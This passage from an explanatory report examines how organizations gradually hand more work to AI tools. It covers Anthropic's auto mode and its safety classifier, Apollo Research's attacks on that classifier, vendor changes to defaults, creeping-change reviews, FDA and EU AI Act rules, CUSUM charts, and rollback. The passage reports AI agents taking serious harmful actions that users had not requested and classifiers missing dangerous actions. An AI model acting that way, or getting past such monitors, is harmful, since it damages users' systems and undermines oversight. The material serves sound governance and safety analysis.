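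Instead of replacing the person, the tool could also ask rarely and about something the person can judge. People rejected plans 13 times as often as single actions, which may mean that they review well under those conditions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes a similar attempt at Nuro, a company that makes self-driving technology. The engineer Kai Zhou built a prototype that sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90 percent and passed anything sensitive to a person. Zhou shelved the prototype when auto mode came out. Anthropic's study had no group that saw only a tenth of the prompts, so it is unknown whether such people would have stopped more than one dangerous command in seven.

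Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions for harm, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flags each kind. If it flagged auto mode sessions a little over two and a half times as often, serious harm would be equally common in both. Auto mode sessions run longer without a pause, so the safety systems may well flag them more often.

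Some users still check the AI's actions themselves in the cases that matter most. Zhou runs auto mode for all his coding but switches back to approving actions by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, verifies each action when a session touches live infrastructure. He told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Both men decided where to keep a human check, so neither simply drifted into delegating more.

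### Output is easy to count

The feedback imbalance that Dekker describes appears in the case for auto mode. Anthropic reports that customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Software produces both figures automatically as people work, but Anthropic needed 1,053 paid testers to find out how many dangerous commands a person misses, and each session yielded one observation.

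A count of refused actions may not measure safety, even if it seems to. Gusto found that about 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one action that the classifier refused, which both Anthropic and Vorwerck present as evidence that the classifier is useful. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless ones. At that rate, if errors are independent, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so Gusto's figure could come entirely from false alarms. Some of the refusals were probably useful, since Kunsman says the classifier was right when it stopped him. But the percentage doesn't show how many were, and it doesn't count dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

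Stable quality figures can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a software team merges 100 changes a week and has to reverse 2 of them because of faults. After giving a coding agent more of the work, it merges 200 and reverses 4. The manager reports that output has doubled and that the reversal rate is still 2 percent, but twice as many faulty changes now reach customers each week.

The reversal rate may also stay at 2 percent while quality declines, because a team reverses only the faulty changes that somebody finds. If 4 percent of changes are faulty and the team finds half of them, it reverses 2 percent. If 8 percent are faulty and the team finds a quarter, it also reverses 2 percent. The team would find a smaller share if output doubled and nobody hired more reviewers, since the same reviewers would have half as long to read each change. To tell the two situations apart, somebody would have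 to read a sample of the merged changes closely and count the faults that nobody had reported.

The agent's work may not have gotten worse, and the team may be reading less of it because there are fewer errors to find. But while the manager sees the doubled output every Friday, no one can tell whether quality has changed unless someone spends time measuring it.

### Who remembers the first approval

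An organization could lose track of how much it has changed in total because the people who knew the starting point had left, even if everyone judged gradual change perfectly and every check worked as designed. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, about half of the people who were there when the tool was first approved remain after three years, and about a third after five. Newcomers reasonably compare the next step with the practice they found on arrival, since it is the only one they know.

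The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this the shifting baseline. In a short 1995 essay, he argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The stocks can shrink for a century while each generation reports only the part of the loss that it saw. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond suspected that something similar happened on Easter Island, where he thought the forest had vanished over decades instead of in one disaster. Pauly's argument and Diamond's conjecture were not based on measurements of what people remembered.

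The Alaska Airlines jackscrew case gives some support from a better-documented setting. Industry reviewers recommended greasing the jackscrew every 3,600 hours without considering the manufacturer's earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours, and the design engineers did not know about the change. The earlier figure was still on paper, but someone had to know it existed to look for it.

Dividing responsibility can have the same effect even if no one leaves. In the refunds shop, each of the ten steps raised harmful errors by 20 percent. Suppose four managers shared the approvals. Customer service approved the steps on exchanges, unread replies and damage claims. Finance approved the three refund limits. The complaints manager approved the two steps on refused claims, and the sales manager approved access to order histories and the offer of store credit.

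Each manager might even follow a sensible rule that the steps they approve may never more than double the error rate. Customer service and finance would each have raised it by a factor of 1.7, and complaints and sales by 1.4 each, so all four would have stayed within their limit. Together, their steps raised the error rate to 6.2 times its starting level. Something like this happened with MCAS, where engineers assessed each change but nobody evaluated the system as one complete function.

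Vendors can also change what a tool is allowed to do without anyone at the customer approving it. For example, a small firm on a Team plan might have approved Claude Code in 2025 on the understanding that an employee would agree to every command. On 14 August 2026, one week after Anthropic announced the change, new sessions at that firm began running in auto mode. Users who had not chosen a default saw a notice in the product, but such a user may well be a programmer who joined in July and has never heard of that understanding.

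The change would not have reached the firm if its administrator had set the default centrally, because Anthropic did not alter such settings. Enterprise customers got more time, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before switching them over. A first approval can therefore stay in force through a vendor's update if it is recorded as a setting, but one recorded only in an old email has no effect unless someone remembers it.

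Vendors also change checks that customers think they already understand. Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with invented dangerous actions, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a fresh set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version caught. Overall, the share missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Customers could not have seen this improvement, or a change for the worse, by looking at their own settings, which had not changed.

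In some organizations, nobody approved the AI tool's first use. An employee signs up for it to tidy a spreadsheet, a colleague borrows the account to answer customers, and a year later the tool is sending invoices. Because nobody wrote down which tasks it was for or how many errors were acceptable, a manager who wants to know how much its use has expanded has to start by asking the employee what it did in the first month.

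## Reviewing the total against the first approval, and going back

Gradual change calls for a review that compares present practice with the starting point. A manager can begin one by asking an employee what the tool did in its first month. Engineers and regulators have developed more thorough versions for gas terminals, medical software and factories. These differ mainly in how far back the review goes and who has to start it.

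### Creeping-change reviews at gas and power sites

British safety engineers call the problem creeping change. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) describes it as minor, gradual changes that nobody planned or noticed but that together can make a large difference. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had found that operators of ageing offshore installations lacked adequate systems for dealing with it. The institute, a professional body for the energy industry, then commissioned HSE's laboratory to develop a method.

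*Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes a workshop that can cover a whole site in a day. Engineers from several disciplines sit down with managers and with the people who run and repair the plant. The chair works through a list of keywords about equipment, processes, staff and ageing, and the group discusses what has changed under each and what could go wrong as a result. A scribe records each problem with an action, a deadline and the name of the person responsible. The review is quicker and shallower than an ordinary hazard study because it is meant to find neglected areas that deserve a closer look.

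Goff and Holroyd tried it at three sites run by the energy company Centrica. At a gas-fired power station, the group spent half the day on the steam dump, a simple system that had started to give trouble. The station now operated differently, so the steam dump ran more often than its designers had intended. The group at a gas terminal found problems even though the site had recently updated its main hazard study. Across the three sites, the groups also found a study that had stalled when the person doing it changed jobs, and a procedure that lacked rules for overriding automatic shutdowns. At the offshore gas store, only one person who worked on the installation could attend, and only for the afternoon, but they knew things nobody else in the room could have known.

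With a dozen participants and the three people who ran each pilot, one review would take about fifteen person-days. Goff and Holroyd found that the workshop prompts the most useful discussion when it covers a whole site or a large section of plant, where many changes can have built up. For a single piece of equipment, they recommend starting with the whole site.

*Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes how the energy company E.ON has since adapted the method with HSE. E.ON's workshops look back only five years, because participants can remember that far and few of them will have left. That limit would let a lot of drift go unnoticed. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Far fewer would have died if BP had not put maintenance workers in trailers beside a distillation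 column. Goff and Holroyd note that trailers had stood there during shutdowns for 30 years. A five-year review would not have counted them as a change.

E.ON's groups also drop any change that went through the company's formal approval process, because they assume the process dealt with the risk. That assumption has some basis, since the company audits the process periodically. But the task cards that lengthened Alaska Airlines' greasing interval were also formal decisions, and a review of this kind could have set all of them aside. If the small company that pays invoices with an AI tool held such a workshop, the group would discuss only the clerk's unapproved habit of reading faster and skip the rise in the payment limit, which the manager approved.

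The evidence that these reviews work is thin. Holroyd and colleagues say that E.ON's pilot got departments talking to each other, exposed responsibilities that nobody clearly held, and made participants question past decisions. These are the organizers' own observations, and neither paper includes counts of accidents or near misses before and after. E.ON intends to repeat the reviews every five years and may add an annual questionnaire to show whether a site needs one sooner. Questionnaires may be unreliable here. For the same paper, E.ON's partners at HSE sent hazardous sites a questionnaire with more than 30 questions and got seven replies. The answers grew shorter towards the end of the questionnaire, and the HSE partners acknowledge that people may have written what they thought the regulator wanted to hear.

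A letting agency could do this review in an hour. The manager would bring the first approval, so that nobody had to rely on memory, and meet with the employee who reads the drafts and someone from another branch. They would ask what the tool does now that the approval doesn't mention, which systems it can reach, how long the employee spends on each draft, and what the vendor has changed. The employee is the most important participant, for the same reason as the offshore worker.

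### The FDA's rule on software changes since the last clearance

The creeping-change workshop happens only if someone decides to hold it. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) calls for a comparison at every change. A company that sells cleared medical software may fix faults and add features without asking the agency, unless a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or greatly alters the intended use. For each change, the company should compare the changed product with the version the FDA most recently cleared, however many smaller changes it has made since. Once the combined effect of the changes crosses the threshold, the company should file for a new clearance. Until then, it must document each change.

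When the company files, it should also describe earlier changes that were too small to need a filing, if its first application would have covered those features. The FDA's examiners can then see the total change. When the company makes several changes together, it should assess them both separately and as a group, which Boeing's engineers did not do adequately for MCAS.

The FDA's way of judging risk suits AI tools better than counting past failures. Software faults are systematic, so manufacturers often cannot estimate how likely they are. When they can't, the FDA tells them to judge risk by the severity of the harm alone. A shop that followed this advice when using an AI tool for refunds would treat the move from drafting replies to paying out money as a large step, even if the tool had never made an expensive mistake.

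Each new approval resets the baseline, so comparing the error rate only with its last approved level can miss the total increase. Suppose the refunds shop, whose harmful errors rose by 20 percent with each of ten steps, had to get outside approval whenever the rate passed double its last approved level. It would need approval at step four, when the rate reached 4.1 per 10,000, and again at step eight, when it reached 8.6. The shop would face two outside reviews before the rate reached 12.4 at step ten, instead of none. Each reviewer would see that the rate had roughly doubled, but the second would have to ask for the original file to see that it had more than quadrupled since the first step.

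The manufacturer also makes the first judgment about whether a change needs a new filing. FDA inspectors can ask for the records, but a company that underestimates the effect of its changes may keep selling the product until they do. Firms have a reason to underestimate, since a new filing takes time and money. The law firm Sidley (2017) recounts that when the FDA issued a version of its general guidance on device changes in 2011, manufacturers complained that it would multiply the number of filings. In 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it. The FDA's 2017 software guidance is not binding, and the FDA supports it with reasoning and worked examples but no figures on harm prevented.

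### Whether small changes add up under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar trigger. A provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must put it through a conformity assessment, a documented check that it meets the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and must be assessed again. A change qualifies if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Anyone who makes such a change, including a customer, takes on the provider's duties.

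Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification. He is less sure about smaller changes to the same system, such as the retailer using it for every vacancy or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, or the vendor replacing the underlying model.

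The definition refers to "a change" in the singular and does not settle whether a series of small changes can count together. It does use the first assessment as the reference point, not last month's version, so if the tenth update pushes a system out of compliance, that update should trigger a new assessment even if it is tiny. But someone has to test the whole system to find this out, and a provider who looks only at what the update altered has no reason to do that.

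Schnurr proposes checking periodically whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. The law does not include this check, and he offers it as an option for the EU's AI Office to weigh against the extra work for companies. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would have to do some of that work, although he writes in a personal capacity. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the matter.

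Even a periodic check could miss changes that spread between systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how easily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients and makes it more accurate. The ward system is unchanged, but it now receives estimates it was never tested on and may get worse at spotting patients in trouble. A review of either system on its own would find nothing wrong, so somebody at the hospital has to test them together.

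Providers can also avoid later reviews by describing a wide range of future changes in the first assessment. This is sensible if they test the system under those changes at the time, but if they only list the changes, they have in effect approved them all in advance without checking any.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A system put on the market before the relevant date comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. This gives its provider a reason to keep each change small, and unless regulators add the changes up, the system could stay outside the rules for years.

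General-purpose assistants are even harder to review, because no first assessment ties them to one purpose. A company might give every employee an assistant for everyday writing. Someone in the personnel department uses it to summarize CVs, and a colleague later asks it to compare the candidates. Schnurr points out that the assistant may come to support a high-risk purpose in this way without anyone deciding that it should. The company has no baseline to compare these uses against unless it writes one itself.

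### Permissions that lapse

None of these reviews work if nobody does them. An organization can guard against this by giving a step an end date. The small company might raise its payment limit to £250 until 30 June, after which it returns to £100 unless the manager renews it. If everyone forgets, the clerk goes back to approving more payments, which is annoying but safe. However, invoices may pile up in the first week of July if the manager is on holiday.

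Utah's agreement with Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions, runs for twelve months, so the state must make a fresh decision for the pilot to continue. *R-BED*, a testing framework, applies the same idea to AI systems more generally by limiting authorizations to 90 days.

An end date does not guarantee a careful review. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set an end date for sixteen of the new surveillance powers. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It extended the other two several times and let them lapse in 2020. The dates did force Congress to debate the powers repeatedly, but by then agencies had used them for years, and the powers had supporters and routines built around them. An AI tool that saves the clerk two hours a day will also have supporters and routines built around it by the time its approval comes up for renewal.

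Frequent renewals also lead to the reflex approval that Anthropic found with its permission prompts. If an organization had taken ten steps and each expired every 90 days, somebody would face about 40 renewals a year and would again be judging small permissions one at a time. It is better to have all ten expire on the same day, once or twice a year, with the first approval attached to the form. The reviewer can then ask whether the organization would grant all ten permissions together today, and may decide to keep seven of them.

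Automatic expiry works best for access that nobody uses. Since 2020, Google's Android has withdrawn sensitive permissions from apps that a phone's owner has not opened for a few months. A similar rule might have narrowed the broad access that Amazon's Kiro inherited from an engineer, if the engineer rarely needed it. Such a rule would not remove a permission that a tool uses every day, however risky that permission had become.

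### Adding up small deviations from a fixed target

Between reviews, an organization can use a chart to help spot trends. Goff and Holroyd describe a case that shows why it might need one. Fuel leaks on the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft increased fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to around 40 a year, and nobody noticed because nobody analysed the trend. In 2006 leaked or overflowing fuel caught fire on one Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. If the leaks rose evenly, they rose by about 1.3 a year, while chance alone would move a yearly count of 10 up or down by about 3, so comparing each year with the one before would have shown mostly noise.

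The British statistician E. S. Page (1954) published a remedy in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, a paper on quality control in factories. His cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from a target that stays the same. If *x*ₜ is the count in month *t*, *T* the target and *k* a little slack to absorb ordinary variation, the running sum is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *T* − *k*)

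A good month lowers the sum, but never below zero, so a long run of good months cannot hide a later decline. When the sum passes a limit set in advance, someone investigates.

Suppose the refunds shop has an employee read 1,000 of the tool's replies each month and count those that need a correction. The count at the first approval was 50, so the shop uses 50 as the target and allows a slack of 5. The table compares the running sum with a simpler chart of the change from one month to the next. Either one raises an alarm when it goes above 20.

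| Month | Replies needing correction, per 1,000 | Change from the month before | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 46 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 57 | +11 | 2 |
| 4 | 52 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 61 | +9 | 6 |
| 6 | 55 | −6 | 6 |
| 7 | 64 | +9 | 15 |
| 8 | 58 | −6 | 18 |
| 9 | 66 | +8 | 29 |
| 10 | 62 | −4 | 36 |

The running sum raises an alarm in month nine. The monthly changes never come close to 20, and in half of the months the tool appears to be improving. Comparing each month separately with the target wouldn't have helped much either, because the usual alarm level for such a chart is three standard deviations above the target, about 71 here, and no month reaches it.

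The running sum is also less prone to false alarms. If the tool stayed at 50 and the errors were independent, the running sum would pass 20 by chance roughly once in twenty years, and the monthly change would do so about once in five. If the rate jumped from 50 to 60 and stayed there, the monthly comparison would have about a 15 percent chance of catching the jump in the month it happened, and after that it would be comparing 60 with 60. The running sum would take about five months on average to catch it. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other method with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay in detecting a change of known size. His proof assumes independent observations, and errors in the shop's replies may not be independent if one badly worded template causes a batch of them.

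At a minute per reply, someone spends about 17 hours a month reading replies for the chart. The chart also works only for errors common enough to count, so the shop could use it to track corrections but not the few replies that do serious harm.

A chart of errors also leaves out how much the tool does, which an organization can track on a fixed scale too. Suppose a software company records each month the share of its work that an AI tool leads under human supervision, and the share rises from 1 percent in February to 25 percent in August. An even rise would be four percentage points a month, and a manager who compared only neighbouring months might see nothing remarkable. Because the scale stays fixed, anyone can compare August with February and see the whole change.

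The scale stays fixed only if the ratings are consistent. If the company has an AI model rate the tasks, and a newer model applies a looser standard for what counts as leading, the scale shifts. The company could test for this by having people rate a sample of tasks from both months without knowing which month each came from. The share also measures how much is delegated, not how dangerous the delegation is. It could rise while people check the tool's work more closely than before, or while they stop checking it.

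### Whether a small step is cheap to take back

A review achieves little if the organization can't act on it. Defenders of gradual trust claim easy reversal as one of the main advantages of small steps, as does Dekker when he advises treating them as experiments.

The jackscrew case supports the claim. After the crash, Alaska Airlines greased the jackscrew about four times as often. At Boeing's estimate of the time per job, that took about 50 extra person-hours per aircraft over 10,000 flight hours, which an MD-80 at Alaska flew in two to three years. The airline could have gone back to a shorter interval at any time in the 1990s for very little money, but it didn't, because nobody there thought the long interval was a problem.

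On paper, going back is easy for medical software too. Under FDA guidance, a change made only to return a product to its last cleared specification probably needs no new filing, though the manufacturer should still check the effects. At the hospital with four AI systems, for example, withdrawing the update would disrupt the other vendors' systems a second time if those vendors had adjusted them to the new risk scores.

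Losing staff is often the larger obstacle to going back. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying that a voice bot had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union objected that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. A month later the bank admitted that it had misjudged the need for the jobs, apologized and offered the 45 people the chance to stay. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. The bank could reverse its decision easily because it still employed the staff, while Klarna had to find and train new ones.

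Even when the same people remain, they may have become worse at the job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology) looked for this effect. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots, and from then on they used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

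The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, when working without it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers' explanation is that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive without them.

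The design can't rule out other causes, because patients weren't randomly assigned to the earlier or the later period. The centres also got busier, going from 795 of these colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, with and without AI, and hurried doctors may find less. With the AI's help, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, more than they found without it in those months but fewer than they had found alone in the earlier period. That pattern fits a lost skill that the AI only partly makes up for, but it also fits tired doctors or patients who had fewer adenomas to find. The study lasted only a few months, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

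If the effect is real and carries over to other work, bringing a reviewer back may restore only part of the protection. The reviewer who caught nine serious errors in ten let harm through about once every 100 months. If the tool handled the cases alone for a year and the reviewer came back with the same proportional loss as the Polish doctors, the reviewer would catch about 71 percent of serious errors, and harm would get through about once every 34 months.

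Organizations can limit the loss by keeping people in practice. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis of flight data found that manual control errors had increased. The small company could do the same by having the clerk go through every tenth invoice without seeing the tool's answer. This would take up a tenth of the time the tool saves and give the company an up-to-date count of the tool's errors.

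Rollback has been most expensive when an organization waited for an accident. Uber stopped testing its cars on public roads for about nine months after the death in Tempe, and when it resumed it again paid for two people in every car. Airlines in the United States could not fly the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing had widened the role of MCAS during development, and it narrowed that role by rewriting the software to compare two sensors and act only once each time the nose pitches up too far. In January 2020 the company expected the total cost to exceed $18 billion.

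AI developers and their customers have also restored checks after less serious trouble. In July 2026 OpenAI brought back a paused long-horizon model, which is meant to work by itself for long stretches, and added monitoring. Amazon responded to the Kiro outage by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. In both cases the tool kept its task under an added check, so the company could keep most of the benefit. These checks take continuing work, such as having a second engineer read every change to a live system, and it is tempting to drop them after a year without trouble.

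Some steps can't be undone, because restoring a check does not reverse what happened without it. Microsoft could stop its Copilot from returning code that owners had since made private, but anyone who had already read the passwords in it would still know them. The easiest steps to undo are those with delayed effects, such as payments that leave the account after two days.

### When a review should raise the baseline

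Sometimes a review should end with a new baseline rather than a return to the old one. In effect, the FDA set a new baseline each time it cleared a changed device, and the sceptics are right that an old standard can be too strict for a better tool. But drift happens when an organization simply accepts whatever practice has developed, so the reviewer needs a reason for the new baseline that does not come from the practice itself.

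When the refunds shop's running sum passes 20, the manager could stop the alarm by raising the target from 50 corrections per 1,000 replies to 62. Whether that is legitimate depends on where the extra corrections come from. Suppose the shop has added damage claims, which now make up 200 of every 1,000 replies, and 22 of those 200 need correcting. The other 800 need 40 corrections, the same rate as at the first approval. If employees got 24 in 200 wrong when they wrote damage-claim replies themselves, the tool has not become worse at its old work and does the new work at least as well as people did, so the manager can fairly raise the target.

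The same total could hide a decline. If 48 of the 800 older replies and 14 of the 200 new ones need correcting, the total is again 62, but the tool now makes a fifth more errors on the tasks it started with. Raising the target would make that decline part of the standard. The shop should find out why the tool got worse and, from then on, keep a separate target for each task.

The baseline should also change when performance improves. The FDA requires a new filing for changes that could significantly improve a device as well as for those that could make it worse. Likewise, if a new model cuts the shop's corrections from 50 to 20, the manager should lower the baseline to 20.

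The person who raises a baseline should have the old one in front of them, which the reviewers who lengthened the recommended greasing interval for the jackscrew did not. The NTSB called for technical data before any such extension. That is a good test for AI tools too, with counts from a trial in place of the engineering data. It also helps if the person who signs does not gain from the time saved. In a small firm, that person could be the outside accountant or the manager of another branch. The new baseline should be dated and filed with the old one.

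An organization shouldn't change a rule just because it has worked differently for a long time. Suppose the review shows that employees at the letting agency stopped reading the tool's repair letters a year ago and no tenant has complained. Before changing the rule to match, the agency should have someone read every repair letter for a month and count the mistakes, as it could have done before the reading stopped. If there are hardly any, the manager can drop the check and record the figure that justified it.
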